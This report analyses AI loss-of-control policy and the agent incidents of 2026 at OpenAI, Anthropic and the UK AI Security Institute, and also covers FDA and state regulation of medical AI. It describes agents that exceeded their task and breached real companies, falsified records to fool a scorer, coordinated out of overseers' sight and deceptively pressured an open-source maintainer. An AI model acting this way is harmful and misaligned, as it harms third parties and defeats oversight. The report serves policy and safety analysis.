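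The proposed superintelligence ban instead defines AI by its capabilities. The sponsors' summary says it covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as AI capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. The ban could therefore apply to a perfectly obedient system but not to a disobedient one with limited capabilities. Regulators would not have to prove loss of control after the event, but the summary does not say whether AI would be compared with an average person, an expert or the best human at each task. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September 2026, and Axios reported that its full text was not yet public.

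### Four invented cases

The table below assumes that each frontier developer is large enough to meet the American thresholds and has signed the EU Code, and that the bills became law with the wording described above.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing program miscalculates | No | No | No | No | No |
| An agent turns off its own logging and harms nobody | Only if it deceives the developer and raises catastrophic risk | Yes, as a risk to assess | Arguably | Yes, if the model is on the market | Only if capable enough |
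| People copy an open-weight model that its developer wants back | No | Arguably, as a risk to assess | Doubtful as an incident | Probably not | Only if capable enough |
| A hospital cannot work without its AI | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Only if capable enough |

Suppose the dosing program puts a decimal point in the wrong place and two patients die before nurses notice and switch it off. That is a malfunction, and at most what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. The program is also far too small for these laws. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply from 10^26 training operations, and the Kill Switch Act from $100 million worth of computing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Medical product and negligence law would have to deal with the deaths,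 and is better suited to them.

If the program ran on a frontier model, the EU Code would require the model's developer to report the deaths within ten days of learning that the model was involved, even though nobody had lost control of the program. Under SB 53, the developer would have to decide, without guidance from the statute, whether a fatal error that nurses could stop was "loss of control".

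The definitions differ more on the agent that turns off its logging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count it, because the company can easily regain control. Carlucci and colleagues would count it if the missing records kept people from auditing the agent's changes before serious harm could follow. Under SB 53, the company must report it only if the agent used deception and thereby showed an increased risk of catastrophe, and an agent that openly switched off the log to save disk space probably did neither. The Kill Switch Act covers it most clearly, as concealment or as subversion of a monitoring mechanism. But that bill applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It is unclear whether a company that qualified through its public models would also have to report on an unreleased one.

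Whether the copied open-weight model has escaped control depends on whose control the law means. Each copy has a holder who can switch it off, so each is still under someone's control. But neither the developer nor any government can modify or shut down all the copies, which arguably fits the EU Code's reference to "humans". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list unauthorised access to weights, which doesn't cover these downloads because the developer authorised them. If a thief took a closed model, the theft would count immediately under the FRONTIER Act, but under SB 53 only if it led to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act also treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, and release is the more useful time for a law to act. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't work for the copied model, because it is written for hosted services and exempts those who operate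 or share a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The last case is the hospital's AI, which has followed every instruction. Managers could switch it off today, but ambulances would queue and patients might die. Under the Singapore Consensus, this would count as passively ceding control if the hospital had no clear way to regain it, though one hospital is a very small example of what the definition is meant to cover. The American definitions fit badly because they depend mostly on incidents, evasion or unintended goals, and there has been no incident here. Under the EU Code, a lawyer could argue that people can no longer "reliably" shut the model down, although the switch works.

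The Kill Switch Act would direct officials writing rules under it to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require AI companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. That duty would fall only on the AI company, so a hospital that relies on the software would still need staff who can run the wards without it.

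## How strong is the evidence that AI systems slip out of control?

Until July 2026, lawmakers had to judge the risk of losing control of AI mostly from laboratory studies and invented cases. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. All three had been running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent attacks a practice target and passes by retrieving hidden data called a flag. They had switched off filters that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

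### The breach of Hugging Face

The problems at OpenAI began in May, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent in training needed a file it could not access, so it left a note for other agents on an internal software server. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also reached the open internet without permission, and around then an OpenAI team saw signs of both problems.

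On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the server offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of that response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

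Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the hosting site Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and found no tampering with the public models on its site. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI staff connected the attack with their own agents, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

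Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. Its staff first tried commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

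OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents had been after the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as a proper solution. Many of the agents already had the flag, the answer they needed to submit. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

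People had made the Hugging Face breach much more likely. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also given the agents a shared password to a shared server, and it carried on after warnings in May, June and July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, both focus on those missed warnings.

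Nobody had told the agents to attack a third party. Their instructions allowed only one way into the practice target. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. In the cases the investigators read, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human supervisors.

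OpenAI regained control slowly. On 19 July, the day of the alert, the agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July responders stopped the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked outgoing network traffic from the research environment. By 25 July the company had halted all training and use of the model. OpenAI did not lose control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible. Carlucci and colleagues' test is whether people can intervene before serious harm occurs, and by that test OpenAI arguably lost control for about eleven days.

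Outsiders still know less about the case than the long reports suggest. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The investigation did not cover whether the company had seen a wider pattern of such incidents. The investigators could not run the main model, and because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

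### Three companies that Anthropic's models broke into

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, informed its testing partner and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. The account gives no date for notifying any government authority.

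Because Anthropic and its partner, a firm called Irregular, had misunderstood each other, the test machines were connected to the internet. The models' prompt said the machines were not connected, so a model that came across a real company had some reason to treat it as part of the test.

The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the invented target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in all four runs it continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it. At one point it reasoned that this was "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then concluded that everything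 was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the victim had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic says that none of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts, so in that sense it had control throughout. But that control did little to help the company attacked in April, for example, because nobody at Anthropic knew until July that the tests needed to be stopped.

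### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

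In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. Another agent left accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

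AISI found no real-world harm, although it admits that in several cases this depended on an alert person. Its security team spotted odd network traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour staff had ended every run. The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI could have stopped them on 25 July if it had been monitoring the test live.

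AISI had made other mistakes too. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

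Reports of such incidents can come late. The Australian government learned on 10 September of a June incident involving a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at least ten weeks after it happened. These dates do not show what the AI agent did or what people had misconfigured, so the case is better evidence of late reporting than of AI slipping out of control.

### What the controlled studies measure

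A good experiment would separate causes that an incident mixes together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which appeared in October 2026, grades the quality of 19 experiments and other empirical studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They classed a finding as speculative if the study was insufficient on any of these criteria. If most of its marks were middling, they rated the finding "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. They could rate it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" only if most of the marks were good.

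Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, which means gaming the score without doing the task as intended. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it reached opposite results. Situational awareness, a system's grasp of what it is and where it is running, was rated weakly implausible. No study scored well on whether its result would hold in the real world.

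The label "weakly plausible" seems odd given that 700 agents attacked a company. This is partly because the search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The label also rates the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event, and evidence can be weak even when the event is already happening.

The paper also gives a reason why laboratory evidence may stay weak. Responsible researchers can't let a dangerous agent loose on real companies, so their tests of the most dangerous properties will always be somewhat artificial. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did let agents loose on real targets, by accident. But their incidents make poor experiments, because nobody varied one condition at a time, and AISI still can't say when its agent believed its targets were real. In one incident, Mythos 5 decided that the real internet was a simulation. That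 may be a sign of weak situational awareness, which would fit one of the paper's low grades, though one case proves little.

In November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to forecast which models would be likeliest to get out of control. Their premise, borrowed from criminology, is that serious trouble takes a motive, the capability to act on it and a way past whoever is watching. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks, combined the results into three factors and multiplied them:

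risk score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Because the three factors are multiplied, a low value on one pulls down the whole score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.064. A model with 0.5 on all three would score 0.125, nearly twice as much, although its average is lower.

The team then ran each model through 400 simulated cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). A case counted as a failure only if the model both completed a harmful goal and got past another AI that checked its record afterwards. Models with higher risk scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attributed to evasion.

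That result is promising but has limits. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the team compared scores and failures scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Each simulated scenario also combined one kind of motive, one capability and one form of evasion, the same components that make up the score. The score may therefore be much worse at predicting failures outside designed scenarios.

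The summer's incidents show another problem with putting such a score into law. Anthropic's models did not have to evade monitoring, because nobody was watching the runs closely enough. At OpenAI, the monitoring worked in June, but people let the test continue. A model with an evasion score near zero could have done the same damage. The framework rates models, but at both companies much of the weakness was in the organisation running the model.

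### Early warnings or poor test security?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence by one of the outside investigators, suggests in its subtitle that the breach might be the last warning shot we get. On this reading, the agents' conduct came from their training, so closing a network port would not correct it, and it will get worse as models improve. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's finding that attempts to probe hidden files and test systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased.

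Anthropic interprets its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). It believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says much the same about its production guardrails. Both companies have an interest in saying so, because customers use the public versions. But their argument is serious, because closed network connections, solvable tasks and human monitoring would have prevented most of what happened in July, and none of these requires a scientific breakthrough.

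*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautions that disclosures from two companies in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report adds a third source, but it is not fully independent because the agents that caused trouble ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already appeared in the two companies' disclosures.

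The two readings are partly compatible, and OpenAI's repairs in July help show where they differ. On 5 and 6 July, its engineers fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but agents had found new ones by the 8th. On 20 July, OpenAI contained the agents by shutting down the test and cutting off the network. It later removed the shared server from its research environment, and admitted that these measures slowed its research. So engineering can contain these agents, at least for now, if a company is willing to accept slower research. It is doubtful that companies will keep accepting this while they race one another, and that depends more on their incentives than on the technology.

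Further tests could settle a good deal of the dispute.

| What to observe | Result that favours an early warning | Result that favours poor test security |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests with solvable tasks, clear limits and live monitoring | Agents still go after outsiders | The behaviour nearly disappears |
| Successive models under equal security | Newer models do it more often or hide it better | Newer models stop sooner |
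| Ordinary use with safeguards on | Similar attacks turn up | A thorough search finds none |
| An order to stop | Agents work around it | Agents stop |

The first of these would take little effort. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. If AISI repaired the test and saw no overstepping in 43 new runs, the probability of that result with an unchanged underlying rate would be well below one in 10,000. This assumes that the runs are independent, but AISI's were not entirely so, because some agents used what others had left behind. The second row has one encouraging observation so far, which is that the newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped. However, it had already broken into a company by then, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three separate incidents.

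Nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of control outside a test. In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the agents were in training or evaluation, and people could stop them once they knew what was happening. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and these accounts give no sign that any model was pursuing a long-term plan of its own. The incidents also don't show how a capable agent would behave if it expected people to shut it down and had other computers it could run on.

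AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but how much it reassures depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old runs, and Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

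## What does health care show about keeping AI under legal control?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. Health care therefore has about thirty years' experience of requiring official permission before an AI system is sold. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that the agency authorised ten AI-enabled devices in the first decade and 253 in 2024. By September 2026 its public list had grown from 1,451 to 1,614 in a year, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. Radiology accounts for 76% of the list, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so most of this experience comes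 from tools much narrower than a frontier model.

### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which depends largely on the maker's intended use. A program that checks brain scans for bleeding is a device, but one that books the scans is not, because Congress excluded software for running a health care facility in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the other exclusions: electronic patient records, software that only stores or displays certain data, tools for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, and some software that advises clinicians.

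FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in class II, moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and test results. When FDA's list of AI devices had 1,247 entries, 96% had come through 510(k). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead. Makers of class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A 510(k) clearance mainly shows that a device compares well with an older one, which is less than many patients would assume.

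The classification can be very specific. In April 2026, an FDA order put in class II certain software that helps physicians diagnose skin lesions, for use only by physicians trained in skin cancer. Because the category specifies the task, the part of the body and the user, an inspector can design a fair test.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the maker later wants to change it significantly, it generally has to file a new 510(k) or, for an approved class III device, a supplement. That is reasonable for an artificial hip but suits AI badly, because a company can improve a model every few months by retraining it. Under the ordinary rule, the company must either file again for each significant change or leave patients with the older version.

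FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker seeks permission for future changes together with permission for the device. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress gave the agency explicit authority in December 2022. FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025, more than six years after the proposal. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

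1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol reduces the risks.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the maker can make any change within the plan without filing a new application. According to FDA training slides, the plan's third part should cover the changes together as well as one by one, since changes that are harmless alone may interact badly.

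Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans, trained on data from five city hospitals. The company expects to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals, so its plan describes that change and commits to keeping the same task, type of scanner and users. Under the protocol, the company will test each new version on 2,000 scans, 400 of which show bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. FDA's 2024 guidance recommends test data from several sites other than those used for training (transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024). To pass, the tool must find at least 85% of bleeds at every hospital, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the overall share it finds must be at least 90%. In the third part of the plan, the company notes that retraining could make the tool worse for its existing patients, and promises to keep the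 old version ready to restore.

A year later, a retrained version finds 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94%, with a confidence interval of about 91% to 96%, so it passes the first test. But at one rural hospital it finds only 30 of 40, or 75%, so it fails the second test and the company can't install it. If the plan had contained only the overall pass mark, the company could have installed a tool that missed one bleed in four at that hospital while still complying with its plan.

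If the company also wanted the tool to find tumours, the plan would not cover that change, because it mentions only bleeding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the current guidance for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

The statute also lets FDA require the maker to report if the device stops working as intended under the plan. A rival that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version FDA originally reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under the plan, which prevents a slow decline from one product to the next.

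The weak point is that the company runs the tests itself. Unless the plan requires fresh scans for each test, the company could keep retraining and retesting on the same 2,000 scans until a version passed by luck. The 2024 guidance also covers devices that install updates automatically, so an update could reach patients before anyone had looked at it. Whether that is safe depends almost entirely on how well the company and FDA chose the pass marks, and FDA's recommendations for the plan's contents are not binding.

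### FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes submissions from patients, health care providers and device companies. The discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and an alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

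Companies are developing generative AI medical devices without waiting for FDA to decide how to regulate them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, one from Cognita and one from Aidoc. Both received FDA's "breakthrough" designation in 2026, as did a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

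The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales, the consequence of relying on a wrong output and what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for the second scale: the software informs, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing medication as an example of acting alone.

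Prescription renewals show how the scales would work. Software that drafts a renewal for a doctor to sign directs an action. Software that issues renewals under a doctor's supervision is one level higher, and software that issues them with no doctor involved is fully autonomous. The rating on the other scale depends on the drug, because a mistaken renewal of a skin cream matters much less than one of a blood thinner. This ordering is sensible, but FDA has not said how much evidence each combination would need. Covington adds that it is unclear how the scales fit the existing three classes.

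A single conversation can also move along the first scale. A patient might ask what a blood test measures, and ten messages later the tool might tell them to stop taking a tablet. FDA is considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations, and whether telling users to talk to their doctor makes a tool any less directive. The agency acknowledges that some patients would not notice a wrong answer.

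No company can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot, so the FDA proposes assessing competence, roughly as medical boards assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. More realistic trials would follow, such as running it on past patients' data, having it talk to people who play patients, or using it in "shadow" mode, where it produces answers that nobody uses for treatment.

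Lenz points out that this closely resembles the testing that device makers already do under other names. She also thinks FDA has skipped the prior question of how a maker should specify what a tool with such variable outputs is supposed to do. Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a doctor's blind spot endangers her own patients, while a model's blind spot is repeated at every hospital that uses it.

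The most important question in FDA's discussion paper is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Lenz reports that FDA has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. It may also need new powers to enforce the monitoring. Congress has ordered FDA to report on what changes in the law it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar but broader recommendation in 2024. Others think the present law is flexible enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA has even considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

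Early sale makes sense if a hospital finds errors quickly and can switch the tool off, but not if errors stay hidden, as they did for years with the sepsis tool. A regulator could limit early sale to devices whose errors will show up in records the hospital already keeps.

Many of these products will run on a general-purpose model from another company. FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, even though that maker doesn't control the underlying model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could suddenly change a medical product without any action by its maker. FDA has asked what contracts or technical controls would let device makers detect such updates. It also suggests that developers of general-purpose models could file information about them with the agency, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. Filing would be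 voluntary, so developers could withhold this information even though they know the most about their models.

### What the device rules leave out

A company can stay outside device law by describing its product as non-medical. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom says the feature needed no application to FDA. That may well be correct, since the Cures Act excludes software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle. But a person with diabetes may treat the feature's advice about food as advice about managing the disease.

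General chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. A developer that sells a model for writing, programming and conversation has not obviously intended it for diagnosis, even if users describe their symptoms to it every day. FDA's discussion paper acknowledges that some generative AI in health care may fall outside the agency's oversight, but does not say which functions are devices. That is hard to decide because a test of intention works best when the maker has one purpose in mind, and makers of general-purpose models have many.

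The exemption for clinical decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians, applies only if the software offers its recommendations to a health care professional and the professional can independently review the basis for them. A chatbot for patients fails the first condition. The second is difficult for a large neural network to meet, because nobody can yet reliably trace an answer through its weights. A model can write a plausible explanation of its advice, but that explanation may not describe how the model produced it. A tool that cites the guideline and test results it relied on would have a stronger case for exemption, because a doctor can check them.

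An insurer may use software to help decide whether an operation is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. If the insurer refuses, the patient may go without the operation, as could happen if a doctor misread a scan. But the refusal is a coverage decision, and in the United States state insurance regulators are largely responsible for overseeing such decisions.

### What the states have passed

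State legislators have written many bills on AI and health but passed relatively few. *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (Lattof, 2026), a memo for Colorado's legislature, counts 15 bills in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 168 in 2025. At least two of the 2023 bills passed (about 13%), as did 15 of the 2024 bills (about 23%) and 25 of the 2025 bills (about 15%), though some of the 2025 bills could still pass in 2026.

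These counts are rough. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) found more than 250 bills by August 2025. Lattof's total depends on how an outside database labelled each bill. It leaves out Colorado's law on high-stakes automated decisions but includes a Texas bill that mentioned school health and, separately, AI for grading. The two bills that passed in 2023 did little to restrain AI. Georgia updated its rules on eye assessments to mention AI devices, and North Dakota ordered a study.

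A bill that addresses AI can fail for unrelated reasons. Nevada's governor vetoed one in 2023 because it expanded children's health insurance, not because it included a study of AI. In 2025, however, most of the bills that failed outright dealt with insurers' use of AI.

Four states did pass laws on insurers that year, and they differ in how much they leave to the software.

| Law | Limit on the decision | Other duties or powers |
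|---|---|---|
| Arizona H.B. 2175 | A medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity | The director must use independent judgement |
| Maryland H.B. 820 | Software must not replace a health care provider's judgement or rely on group data instead of the patient's own history | Quarterly reports on whether AI was used in adverse decisions |
| Nebraska L.B. 77 | AI must not be the only basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Insurers must disclose their use of AI |
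| Texas S.B. 815 | An automated system must not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner may audit the tools |

An insurer can easily meet the letter of Nebraska's limit by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Texas went much further by forbidding even partial automation, although it still allows AI for administrative support. Lawyers will probably argue about which of those categories includes a program that summarises a patient's file but leaves out an important test result. Maryland's regulator should at least learn from the quarterly reports how often software is involved in refusals.

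Arizona's law specifies what the medical director must do, whether a spreadsheet, a neural network or a junior employee is involved. Earlier versions mentioned AI, but the final one doesn't, so legislators have no definition of AI to update.

States have also regulated AI in therapy in different ways. Nevada prohibited AI systems from providing a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Illinois legislators passed a bill that bars licensed therapists from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or to communicate therapeutically with clients, but lets them use it for notes and records. The bill does not apply to physicians. Utah allows mental health chatbots and requires suppliers to tell users clearly that they are not talking to a person. It also restricts advertising, protects users' data, and gives companies that meet certain conditions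 a defence against liability.

Researchers could compare patient outcomes in these states. A ban may protect someone from a chatbot that handles a crisis badly, but it may also leave a person on a long waiting list without support. The comparison would be imperfect, because people in Nevada can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist. New York's law on AI companions covers some of that use. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thinking, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human.

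### When does human review help?

Many of these laws rely on a person to check the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. A human reviewer gives patients someone to appeal to and makes it easier to determine who is responsible, which matters for liability. But adding a reviewer does not automatically make decisions more accurate.

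Let e be the share of cases in which the software is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 of them and leaves 30. If she also overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds about 29 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 59. If she overturns only 1%, the total falls to about 40. These hypothetical figures treat all errors as equally serious, but a needless second look at a healthy patient's scan does far less harm than a missed bleed. Still, a legislature that requires human review is assuming that reviewers catch a large share of the software's errors and rarely overturn its correct outputs, and it ought to check whether they do.

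Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, lowers c. Bollinger and colleagues reported signs of it among people who supervise AI agents. Better software can make the problem worse. If a tool errs once in 1,000 cases and a radiologist checks 50 a day, she will see an error about once every 20 working days, but she must stay alert for every case. If she seldom reads scans without help, she may also lose some of the skill she needs to recognise the error.

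Defenders of oversight answer that these faults come from badly organised review, and that people would catch more errors with better training, interfaces and staffing. This argument has considerable merit. A medical director who decides 300 denials in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is too little to read a long medical record, however conscientious she is. Halving the caseload would give her just over three minutes. A radiologist could record her own reading before the interface shows her the software's, so that the software cannot influence her first opinion. Training could include cases in which the tool is known to be wrong.

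All of these cost money, and insurers and hospitals often buy such software to save on staff. As the American Medical Association describes them, none of the four insurance laws specifies how much time a reviewer must have or how many errors she must catch. A regulator could have insurers add test cases with known answers, including some with planted errors, to the reviewers' queue and report the results. An insurer whose medical directors approved nearly every planted error would have trouble claiming that a human had made the decision.

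The same test would suit companies that monitor AI agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite an alert. The open-source maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July knew the project and could say no. Reviewers in companies and hospitals need the same authority to refuse, even when that delays the work.

### What carries over to frontier models

A change control plan would suit frontier models in some respects. Before giving a model more training or new tools, a developer could tell a regulator what it plans to change, which tests it will run each time, and which results would make it stop and ask for permission. The brain-scan example suggests setting a separate limit for each dangerous ability, because a good average can hide one very bad result. FDA's rule about comparing a rival product with the version the agency originally reviewed would also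 be useful. If a regulator let each new version be 5% riskier than the one before, ten updates could raise the risk by 63%. Comparing every version with the one officials originally examined would prevent that.

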